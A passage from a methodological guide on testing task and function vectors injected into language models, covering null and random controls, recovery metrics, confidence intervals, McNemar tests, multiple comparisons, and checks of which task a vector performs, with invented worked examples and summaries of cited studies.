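The other task's vector scored lower than the random one in all three models, perhaps because it made the robot pursue a different goal. This can't be confirmed from the table, which includes scores only for the chosen task. Scoring the other task in the same episodes would have shown whether its vector steered the robot toward that task.

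A double result doesn't show how the two vectors differ. If the tasks are antonyms and French translation, a vector that only made the model answer in French could produce part of the pattern. Antonyms and synonyms are a better pair because both tasks take an English word and return another. The ABA and ABB patterns are better still because they share the same zero-shot prompt and the same two candidate answers, so only the donor's rule differs.

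*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* used a stricter control that stayed within the small set of directions that represent tasks. In one experiment, the right vectors reduced the gap between the model's output and the output expected for the chosen mixture of tasks from 0.23 to 0.06. With vectors from the same plane assigned to the wrong tasks, the gap was 0.14 to 0.20. Being in the right region of activation space therefore accounted for at most part of the improvement, and the rest depended on which vector stood for which task.

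### What to run first on a small budget

1. Another task's vector, scored on both tasks. An experiment that covers several tasks already has these vectors, so the only cost is the extra runs.
2. Five random vectors of equal length. They need no donor prompts, and with 200 queries they take 1,000 short runs.
3. A null vector from shuffled-label prompts, to measure how much of the effect comes from format and vocabulary.
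4. Unrelated heads with outputs of similar size, if the method selects heads. This moves up to second place when the main claim is about those particular heads.
5. Covariance-matched random vectors. These are most useful when the plain random vectors hardly changed the output, since such a control never really disturbed the model.
6. The right vector at the wrong position, if the claim is about where the task representation works.

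## A worked analysis with numbers

Take an experiment with invented numbers. A researcher copies an antonym vector from the final colon of a ten-example prompt and uses it to overwrite the final colon of zero-shot prompts, at a layer fixed in advance. The null vector is the mean over many other tasks, and the wrong-task vector comes from synonym prompts. Every condition uses the same 200 held-out queries:

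| Condition | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no patch | 12 | 6% | 3–10% |
| Few-shot, no patch | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |
| Task vector | 124 | 62% | 55–68% |
| Null vector | 22 | 11% | 7–16% |
| Wrong-task vector | 8 | 4% | 2–8% |

### Recovery and the null-corrected effect

For the task vector, these figures give:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{62 - 6}{90 - 6} = \frac{56}{84} \approx 67\%$$

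The null vector doesn't appear in this formula, so the researcher also needs the null-corrected effect, which is the accuracy with the task vector minus the accuracy with the null vector:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{task}} - A_{\text{null}} = 62 - 11 = 51 \text{ points}$$

Recovery with the null vector is 5/84, or 6%, so content that few-shot prompts for other tasks share explains little of the 67%.

A recovery figure also depends on what counts as full performance. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same ratio to vectors injected into Llama-3.2-3B, but it uses the accuracy of the model's instruction-tuned version as full performance, so a 67% recovery there isn't comparable with recovering 67% of a few-shot gap.

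### Intervals

The table uses Wilson intervals. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ queries, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval for the task vector is 55.1% to 68.4%. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 55.3% to 68.7%. The two differ more in small samples and near 0% or 100%. If a control gets 0 of 20 queries right, the familiar formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%.

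Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. The Python library SciPy computes both.

Published injection experiments often use fewer than 200 queries. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* scored its vectors on 120 queries, with intervals of about ±3 to ±9 points. Cheng and Zhang repeated their best multi-position patch on other models, with ten trials per model, and got 90% transfer in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B. The Wilson intervals are 60–98% and 17–69%, so these trials can't establish that the two models differ.

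Recovery needs an interval too, because all three accuracies in it are estimates. Treating them as independent gives roughly 58% to 75% for the invented experiment. A better method is to resample whole queries, keeping each query's three results together, and recompute the ratio each time. (Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions.)

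All these intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of queries. The researcher tested one antonym vector, and a vector from another donor prompt might score 50% or 70% on the same queries. Extracting ten vectors from different donor prompts and reporting all ten accuracies would show how much the donor prompt matters. The resulting 2,000 answers would not be independent observations, because each query would be answered ten times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error across questions.

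Queries can also depend on each other. An antonym list may contain both "wide" and "narrow", and a model that gets one right will probably get the other right. If the whole list consists of such pairs, 200 queries could provide little more information than 100 independent ones. Miller gives a formula for the standard error that adjusts for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one.

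### Why the comparison is paired

The task vector and the null vector face the same queries. Some words are easy and others hard whichever vector goes in, and comparing the two results for each query removes much of this variation. Miller writes the standard error of the difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. When the same queries tend to succeed under both vectors, $r$ is positive and the error shrinks.

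The researcher therefore needs the result for every query, and can sort the 200 queries like this:

| | Null vector right | Null vector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector right | 18 | 106 | 124 |
| Task vector wrong | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the queries on which the two vectors disagree, here 106 + 4 = 110. If neither vector were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With $b$ queries right only under the task vector and $c$ right only under the null, the exact two-sided p-value (for $b \neq c$) is

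$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

A split of 106 to 4 gives a p-value of about $10^{-26}$, so chance in the choice of queries can't explain the difference. The paired interval for the 51-point difference is about 44 to 58 points.

The test has several versions, and two recent evaluations of language models use different ones. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish model, uses the exact version, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation with a continuity correction:

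$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against both versions because these tests miss too many real differences. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. The choice of version makes no practical difference for a split of 106 against 4, but it can for closer splits.

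### The same recovery with a different null

Now change one number. The null vector gets 110 queries right instead of 22, with 34 queries right only under the task vector and 20 right only under the null. The zero-shot, few-shot and task-vector scores stay the same:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, task vector | 67% | 67% |
| Recovery, null vector | 6% | 58% |
| Null-corrected effect | 51 points | 7 points |
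| Queries favouring task vector / null | 106 / 4 | 34 / 20 |
| Exact p-value | about $10^{-26}$ | 0.08 |

The mid-p version gives 0.058 for the second case, still above 0.05. The paired interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 14 points.

In the first version, the researcher can claim that the antonym vector makes this model give correct antonyms far more often than a vector containing only what other few-shot prompts have in common. The claim covers this prompt format, layer and position.

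In the second version, the patch still closes two thirds of the gap. But the null vector closes most of it too, so the recovery is hardly any evidence that antonym-specific content is responsible. The wrong-task vector's low score doesn't establish this either. That vector may score 4% because it makes the model produce synonyms, whereas the null vector, as a mean over other tasks, supplies the answer format without favouring a competing task.

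The researcher also cannot claim that the two vectors are equivalent, because the interval allows for a real advantage of 14 points and the vectors led to different results on 54 of the 200 queries. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) similarly removed one component of a steering method and kept the rest. All twelve intervals for the effect on the target behaviour included zero, but 285 of 480 pairs of responses had different text. They state that their estimates don't establish equivalence.

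The totals alone could not have settled the question, because scores of 124 and 110 would also result if the model answered 15 queries correctly only with the task vector and one only with the null vector. The exact p-value would be 0.0005, although the difference would still be 7 points and the two separate intervals would still overlap. Readers can't run this test if a paper gives only accuracies.

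In the second version, about 430 queries would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, if the true rates match the observed ones. The researcher should fix that number beforehand, because adding queries until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes false positives more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, so a researcher who uses them can stop early.

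### Searching 140 cells

So far the researcher has tested one layer and one position. Suppose instead that the researcher searches all 28 layers and five token positions, which makes 140 cells. In each cell, a one-sided test at the 5% level checks whether the task vector beats the null vector. Even if the two vectors are equally good everywhere, about $140 \times 0.05 = 7$ cells will pass by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so these cells may well form a cluster that looks like a real peak.

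*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping", because the same data are used to select a result and then to test it. The simplest remedy, as for a layer sweep, is to choose the cell on development queries and test it once on the 200 held-out queries. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) did this with a grid of five layers and four strengths, choosing a setting on separate facts and recording it before scoring the evaluation set.

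If there are too few queries to split, the researcher can make the test stricter instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cells, so a cell passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/140, or about 0.0004. The 106-to-4 split passes easily. The correction is crude when cells are as similar as neighbouring layers, because it treats them as 140 separate chances of error. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that runs paired tests and corrections from a table with one row per item. Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

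The researcher should run the same search for the controls as for the task vector. Suppose the task vector's best cell is the final colon at layer 14, where it scores 62% and the null scores 11%. At layer 10 the null might score 30%. The task vector then leads by 51 points at layer 14, but by only 32 points over the null's best score. For a fair comparison, the researcher should choose each vector's best cell on the development queries and compare the vectors at those cells on the held-out queries.

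Brain-imaging researchers use the same idea when they test thousands of locations at once. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how they shuffle the data many times, record the largest value in the image after each shuffle, and compare the real values with these maxima. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that this works because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest value passes the threshold. For task vectors, the equivalent is to search all 140 cells with each random vector, keep its best score, and compare the task vector's best score with the random vectors' best scores.

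### What twenty random vectors can show

Suppose the researcher injects 20 random vectors of the right length, and the task vector beats them all. It is tempting to report a p-value of zero, since none of the 20 did as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the correct formula. If $b$ of $m$ random vectors score at least as high as the task vector,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

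so the lowest possible value with 20 vectors is 1/21, or 0.048. The formula in effect counts the task vector as one more draw. If it were no different from the others, it would still come first once in 21 experiments. With five random vectors, the lowest possible value is 1/6.

A p-value of zero is most harmful after a search, because no correction for multiple tests can raise it. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 140 cells would take at least 2,799 random vectors, so comparing best scores takes far less computation.

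A task vector that beats all 20 random vectors gets a p-value of 1/21 whether the best of them scores 12% or 61%, so the random vectors' scores belong in the report alongside the p-value. This comparison tests whether the task vector is unusual among vectors, while McNemar's test is for whether the difference between two particular vectors would hold on new queries.

### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

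Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the right answer. The probability of the right answer and its logit difference from a wrong one also capture partial effects, and the three measures can give conflicting results.

Take invented scores (logits) for "Q: wide / A:", where "narrow" is correct, "broad" is the synonym and "a" would start a definition. In the first three rows, every other token has a negligible probability. In the last, a damaging patch has given all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same score:

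| Run | "narrow" | "broad" | "a" | "narrow" minus "broad" | Probability of "narrow" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 3 | 6 | −2 | 0.6% | "a" |
| Few-shot | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 97.6% | "narrow" |
| Task vector | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 26% | "a" |
| Damaging patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002% | arbitrary |

For the task vector, recovery is 0% by accuracy, 26% by probability and 67% by logit difference. The vector has raised the antonym's logit above the synonym's, but the model still starts a definition. Accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the shift towards the antonym. The logit difference does, but it compares only the two words, so it doesn't show that the model failed to answer.

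The damaging patch recovers 33% of the logit difference, although it has destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the unpatched model often favours the wrong answer, so anything that flattens the scores looks like an improvement. They advise checking the two answers' scores separately. Probability doesn't have this problem, but how much it changes depends heavily on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

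Metrics also disagree in real experiments. In GPT-2 small's name task, Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads known to reduce the model's preference for the right answer. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, logit difference detected both heads and probability detected only one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) favors logit difference over the share of flipped answers on the same task. The average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. A patch that cut it to 0.5 in every prompt would remove most of that preference without flipping any answers.

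Accuracy is the natural main measure for a claim that the vector makes the model perform a task. Logit difference is more useful for searching over layers, where a weak effect can show which layers deserve a closer look. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend continuous measures for exploration in general, but find accuracy suitable for confirming a hypothesis. McNemar's test doesn't apply to continuous scores, so *MameLoshnLM* uses paired t-tests for them.

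Deciding in advance how much damage would invalidate a result also helps. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* checks some of its interventions against accuracy on ordinary declarative prompts. If an intervention shifts that accuracy by more than 5 points in any repetition, the study reports the result as uninterpretable rather than null.

### What a report must state

- The model, the prompt format, the source and target positions and layers, and whether the method overwrites or adds, with the strength if it adds.
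- The number of donor prompts, and how much the results vary between vectors from different ones.
- The number of test queries, whether any are related, and the rule for scoring an answer.
- The number correct, with an interval, for the zero-shot, few-shot, task-vector, null and wrong-task runs.
- The recovery and the null-corrected effect, with the two discordant counts and the version of the paired test.
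- The number of layers, positions and strengths tried, the data that decided between them, and whether every control had the same search.
- The number of random vectors and their scores.
- The result for every query, in a file. The Ukrainian study released its raw scores for all 19 models, so anyone can recompute its figures without a GPU.

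## Checking which task the injected vector performs

In the worked analysis, the antonym vector got 124 of 200 queries right and the null vector got 22. A vector for a different task could have produced the same scores. Suppose that for 120 of the queries, the antonym is also the word people most often say with the query, as "cold" is for "hot". For the other 80, the two words differ. Sorting the vector's answers might then give these counts (again invented):

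| Queries | Antonym | Associated word only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 where the two agree | 114 | 0 | 6 |
| 80 where they differ | 10 | 58 | 12 |

The total is still 124, but the model is mostly naming associated words. Comparing against null and random vectors wouldn't reveal this, because they don't carry the association task either and would score just as low. Comparing against the synonym vector wouldn't reveal it, because naming associated words also differs from naming synonyms.

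If $f$ is the intended task and $g$ a rival, a model that performs $g$ perfectly will score

$$\text{accuracy on } f = \frac{\text{number of queries where } f(x) = g(x)}{\text{number of queries}}$$

which is 60% here. Only the 80 queries on which the tasks disagree can show which one the model is doing.

### Twelve month shifts, six sets of months

A study posted on an online forum in August 2026 found a failure of this kind in Llama-3.2-3B. The tasks were "shift by $k$ months", with $k$ from 0 to 11. For $k=3$, the examples pair March with June and April with July, and the right answer for November is February. The study built a function vector for each shift. The original aim was to test whether the twelve vectors form a circle in activation space, as the months do, and they don't. As a control, the study also built vectors from prompts that used only some of the months, and these gave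 the more interesting results.

The authors put every vector through three checks:

- **Competence:** the model had to perform the shift when given the examples.
- **Stability:** they built each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had to point the same way. Their cosine similarity was about 0.98 or higher.
- **Causal effect:** injecting the vector into a zero-shot prompt had to help. Average accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26, and even the worst vector made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely.

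All the vectors passed, although those from the two widest sets of months only narrowly passed on competence. But with vectors from September–December prompts, about 95% of the answers were the month just before or just after the query, split almost evenly, regardless of the intended $k$.

To measure this, they counted the intended answers, subtracted the neighbouring months, and divided by the number of answers. In general, if $D$ is the set of queries on which the two tasks disagree, the margin is

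$$M = \frac{\text{intended answers in } D - \text{rival answers in } D}{|D|}$$

A margin of +1 means that the model always does the intended task, and −1 that it always does the rival. The authors left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the right answer is a neighbour of the query or the query itself, and averaged over the other nine:

| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy, weakest shift | Average margin |
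|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

A model that named months at random would score 1/12 − 2/12, or about −0.08, because there is one right answer and two neighbouring months. The four narrow sets all score well below that. The full set's margin of +0.35 is ambiguous. It could come from 35% intended answers and no neighbouring months, or from 60% and 25%, so the two counts are worth reporting separately.

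### How the average hid the failure

Without an injection, the model repeats the month in the query. This is correct only when $k=0$, so average accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 work and the other nine only make the model name an adjacent month, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, close to the measured 0.26. A vector that only produces adjacent months can be right for a shift of 11 because that shift leads to the previous month. Accuracy can therefore triple while nine of the twelve vectors perform the wrong task. Reporting accuracy separately for each shift would have revealed the problem.

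Averaging over queries can hide failures in the same way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models, and injection almost never lowered a task's mean accuracy below the zero-shot level. The paper notes that this is compatible with earlier reports that steering moves many individual examples in the wrong direction, because large gains on other examples can outweigh those shifts in the mean.

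The competence check did not detect the failure because it tests the model, not the vector. Scores on the check were even higher where the vectors were bad, because shifting months is easier when fewer months are involved. The model also did just as well on months that never appeared in the examples, so it had inferred the general rule. The few-shot run must therefore have contained the right task in some form, but the extraction failed to capture it.

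The stability check shows only that the method extracts the same thing each time. All the shift vectors shared a large component, which made up 80–95% of them, and the number of months added a small correction. If that percentage refers to squared length, two vectors for quite different shifts would already have a cosine of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. The correction was real, since vectors for different shifts differed 9 to 16 times as much as two versions of the same vector, but a cosine of 0.98 mostly reflects the shared component. Subtracting the average of all twelve vectors first would make the check more demanding.

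### Are too few distinct examples to blame?

The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity in the examples. Every prompt had the same number of examples, but a September–December prompt repeated the same three or so months, and the margin falls as the number of distinct months falls. The paper suggests that nine examples with only three distinct inputs don't fully determine the task, so the vector encodes a similar, familiar task instead.

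I doubt this is the whole explanation. For a shift of five, a single pair such as March and August already rules out the task of naming the neighbouring month. Wang and colleagues used more ambiguous examples in another part of their study. "Let: let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", and "menu: menu" fits both copying and translation into French. When they mixed two such examples with every clear one, the heads that form the function vector attended more to the clear ones. In one past-tense experiment, the clear examples' share of attention rose from 32% to 61% when the model could also pass information between examples. Ambiguous examples could plausibly produce a vector for a rival task, but the month pairs aren't ambiguous in this way.

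The four sets that failed are also unbroken runs of months, unlike the two that worked, so the failures could be due to the unbroken runs rather than low diversity. Testing six alternate months (January, March, May, July, September and November) would help separate the two explanations. Diversity can't explain all the differences in margin, because January–April and September–December have the same number of distinct months but margins of −0.70 and −0.94.

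The experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. None of the 672 combinations of vector, layer and strength tested gave the narrow-set vectors a margin above zero. The September–December vectors also failed on queries from those same four months, so unfamiliar months alone don't explain the failure. The margin on these queries was exactly −1, even though copying from the examples should have helped most there.

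They also found that the threshold for counting a test score as real structure can depend heavily on how it is set. One can run the test on 300 sets of random data of the right shape and take the highest score, or keep the real vectors and shuffle which shift each belongs to. The two thresholds were similar for most tests. But judged by the shuffled vectors, the random-data threshold was 145 to 156 times too low for two tests and 100 times too high for another. The shared component may be part of the reason, since shuffling preserves it and random data lacks it.

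The study is a forum post about one model and one family of tasks. It also covers effectively one extraction method, because Hendel and colleagues' method had no effect on the middle shifts and gave negative margins even with all twelve months. The code is public, so testing another family of tasks with a limited set of answers would be an easy way to find out how common the problem is. The study's lesson about scoring doesn't depend on that result, because the formula for overlapping tasks applies to any vector.

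### Does the vector only encode likely output words?

The vector might only make a group of words more likely, such as the names of capital cities, and the model might then pick the one that best fits the query. Almost every experiment should test this alternative explanation.

Todd and colleagues tested this by decoding each function vector into a probability distribution over words, using the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into a prediction. The past-tense vector decoded to past-tense verbs, and the country–capital vector to cities such as Moscow and Bangkok. The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", but the English–French vector gave nonsense.

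They then tried to rebuild a working vector from the words alone. Let $D(v)$ be the distribution that $v$ decodes to and $Q_k$ the same distribution restricted to its $k$ most likely words. They searched for the vector

$$\hat{v}_k = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v} \; \text{CE}\big(Q_k, D(v)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The rebuilt vector promotes the same top words as the original, but need not share anything else with it. These are the zero-shot accuracies after injection:

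| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words give most of the original accuracy for capitals but are clearly not enough for antonyms. The capitals result makes sense because the model already associates "France" with "Paris", so it can answer correctly once something has pushed it towards city names. A country–capital vector is therefore weaker evidence of a stored rule than an antonym vector with the same accuracy.

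The last column is harder to interpret because the full distribution covers about 50,000 words, while an activation has only a few thousand entries, so matching the whole distribution nearly determines the vector's direction. The 39.6% for antonyms therefore doesn't mean that the vector works by promoting words. The results may also understate how well the rebuilt vectors can work, because the model normalises an activation before turning it into a prediction, which discards its length. A rebuilt vector could have the right direction but the wrong length to work when added. Rescaling each one to the original's length would remove this doubt.

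The French vector decodes to nonsense and still works, so decoding isn't a reliable way to identify a task. In a newer method, from *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a trained model generates texts that illustrate a vector. A second language model then reads eight of these texts and picks the vector's concept from ten candidates. For steering vectors in Qwen3.6-27B, this worked as well as the best existing method. But the second model can choose between "shift by five months" and "name a neighbouring month" only if both are on the list, so someone still has to think of the alternative task.

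### Labels without the rule

The problem is worse in classification, where only a few words are likely answers. If a vector makes the model answer "positive" or "negative", the model may judge the review correctly on its own, because it learned about sentiment in training.

Working mostly in Llama 3 8B, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked separately for attention heads that push the model towards the set of labels and heads that favour the correct label over the others. On seven classification datasets, removing the top 3% of the first kind cut the share of answers inside the label set from almost 100% to about 20%. Removing the second kind reduced that share by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

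Injecting the label-set heads' outputs into zero-shot prompts brought accuracy back to the few-shot level, and injecting the other heads' outputs gave lower accuracy. A task vector can thus restore nearly all the accuracy on a classification task mainly by supplying the labels. The other heads did better than the label-set heads on a task with no fixed labels, writing a positive or negative film review.

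Splitting the accuracy in two shows which part a vector supplies:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers in the label set} \times \text{accuracy among those answers}$$

With two equally common labels, a model could reach 48% accuracy by giving a label 96% of the time and being right in half of those cases, which would mean that the vector conveys the labels and the model guesses between them. It could also reach 48% by giving a label only half the time but being right in 96% of those cases.

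A more direct test is to remap the output labels while keeping the underlying task the same, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did. Unedited models followed the new mapping, but the effect of the function vector did not reverse with it. This would be expected if the vector favours particular words.

The same study shows why random controls can't establish which task a vector performs. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector's effect was 0.544, above a random direction's 0.175, but three structured comparison directions had effects at least as large as the target's, between 0.612 and 0.665.

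### Function vectors and concept vectors

A vector can also encode the right task in a way that is specific to one prompt format. Cheng and Zhang's format tests suggested this for patches at many positions, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined it for function vectors. They wrote seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation, in three formats each: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They tested two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

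They selected heads in two ways. For function vectors, they scored heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues did. For what they call concept vectors, they ignored the answer and compared the head's outputs across prompts:

1. For each pair of prompts, compute the cosine similarity between the head's outputs.
2. Make a second table with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair.
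3. Rank the heads by how well the two tables correlate.

A head scores well if it gives similar outputs for antonym tasks written as English questions and as multiple choice, but different outputs for antonym and synonym tasks. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

The two methods chose largely different heads. Their top five lists shared no heads in any model, and their top 20 lists shared between zero and four. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance, so the separation isn't complete.

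In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even for different relations, while vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across formats. This resembles the large component that the month vectors shared.

Geometry alone doesn't show that two vectors perform different tasks, however. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if $J$ describes the effect of a small injection on the output scores, then

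$$J(v + u) = Jv \quad \text{whenever} \quad Ju = 0$$

so adding such a $u$ changes the vector and leaves its effect on the output the same, to a first approximation. The study also found that vectors from entirely different extraction methods could have equivalent effects.

The outputs are therefore better evidence. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English–French translations, and tried to steer them back to the first relation. In one case the first relation was antonyms and the query was "salty". Unsteered, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". These tokens gained the most probability from each antonym vector:

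| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French questions | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean sweet. The French function vector made the model give antonyms in French, and the multiple-choice one mostly made it reproduce the answer format. Across relations, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

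Concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, where nothing else indicates the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt. The experiments don't show whether the two kinds of head work together or the concept heads are a backup.

The heads that represent a relation most consistently may therefore not be the ones that make the model use it. A vector that works in the original format may not carry a general concept of antonyms, and if it fails in another format, the model may still have one. Todd and colleagues' vectors worked in 20 other formats, but those varied only the prefixes and separators, a much smaller change than switching to multiple choice or another language.

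### Scoring every answer by task

Checking which task a vector performs requires few extra model runs, because the outputs already exist. For the antonym experiment, the steps are:

1. **List the rival tasks.** Obvious candidates are copying the query, naming a synonym, naming an associated word, and naming any common adjective. Reading a few dozen outputs will suggest others, which is how the authors of the month study found the neighbour task.
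2. **Choose queries on which the tasks disagree.** If reading the outputs suggested the rival, these should be new queries.
3. **Write down the acceptable answers for each task before scoring.** "Sweet" has at least two antonyms, "sour" and "bitter".
4. **Score every answer under every task,** with a separate count for answers that fit none. If that count is large, the list of rivals is probably incomplete.
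5. **Score the few-shot runs in the same way.** If the model names associated words even with the examples in the prompt, the vector may be a faithful copy of what the model inferred, and the examples are at fault.
6. **Report the results for each subtask,** along with the number of distinct inputs in the donor prompts.

Suitable queries might look like this:

| Query | Antonym | Associated word | Synonym |
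|---|---|---|---|
| deep | shallow | sea | profound |
| early | late | morning | premature |
| sweet | sour, bitter | sugar | sugary |

In the invented example with 80 such queries, the margin is (10 − 58)/80 = −0.60, even though accuracy on the full list is 62%.

Shan (2026) built this kind of selection into the design of *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*. The tasks were three operations on 16 items, such as the letters a to p: take the next item, take the previous one, or reflect the list so that the first becomes the last. Two operations sometimes give the same answer, as with the eighth letter, h, for which the next item and the reflection are both i. Shan dropped such cases whenever an experiment compared the two operations involved.

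Shan then added the difference between "previous" and "next" activations, taken from prompts about numbers, to prompts about letters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The measure was the log-probability of the intended answer minus that of the rival (for the letter i, h minus j). The injection recovered 0.55 of the gap between the two operations. Random vectors of equal length recovered about 0.03, but differences between the wrong pair of operations recovered 0.29, about half as much as the right one. The random-vector control alone would therefore overstate how much of the effect was specific to the operation. The result also held for only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, items and operations.

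The wrong operations may have scored so well only by making j less likely, which the two separate log-probabilities would show.

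## What positive and negative results show about the model

If the antonym vector passes its controls, and scoring every answer by task confirms that the patched model gives antonyms, then injecting the vector at that position and layer is sufficient to produce the behaviour. This doesn't show that the model relies on the same activation in an ordinary few-shot run, because a model can have several ways of computing an answer, and the injection may have triggered one that it rarely or never uses.

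Negative results are ambiguous too. If removing an activation from a few-shot run does no harm, the model may have a second copy of the information. If an injection fails, the position, layer, strength or prompt format may have been wrong. Cheng and Zhang's patches, for example, failed when applied to any one of the positions they tried, but worked when applied to about nineteen positions at once.

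### Two copies of the same information

A model could write the task into two places, A and B, with later layers reading A first and B only if A is empty. Both places would contain "antonyms" in a few-shot antonym run and be empty in a zero-shot run.

| Test | Done to copy A | Done to copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Fill one copy in a zero-shot run | Antonyms | Antonyms |
| Empty one copy in a few-shot run | Antonyms | Antonyms |
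| Write "synonyms" into one copy in a few-shot run | Synonyms | Antonyms |

Running only the first test on B would wrongly suggest that the model normally uses B, and running only the second test on A would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use A. Even together, these tests can't distinguish the two copies, because both copies give the same results. Emptying both at once would stop the model from producing antonyms, which would show that it needs at least one copy but not which one it reads. Only the third test, which replaces the information with conflicting information, shows that the model reads A.

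Real models contain backups of this kind, such as the backup heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* studied. In their experiment with competing examples, Hendel and colleagues overwrote one task's vector with another's while the first task's examples were still in the prompt. This resembles the third test, so it is better evidence of what the model relies on than their zero-shot injections.

### Patches that work through a dormant route

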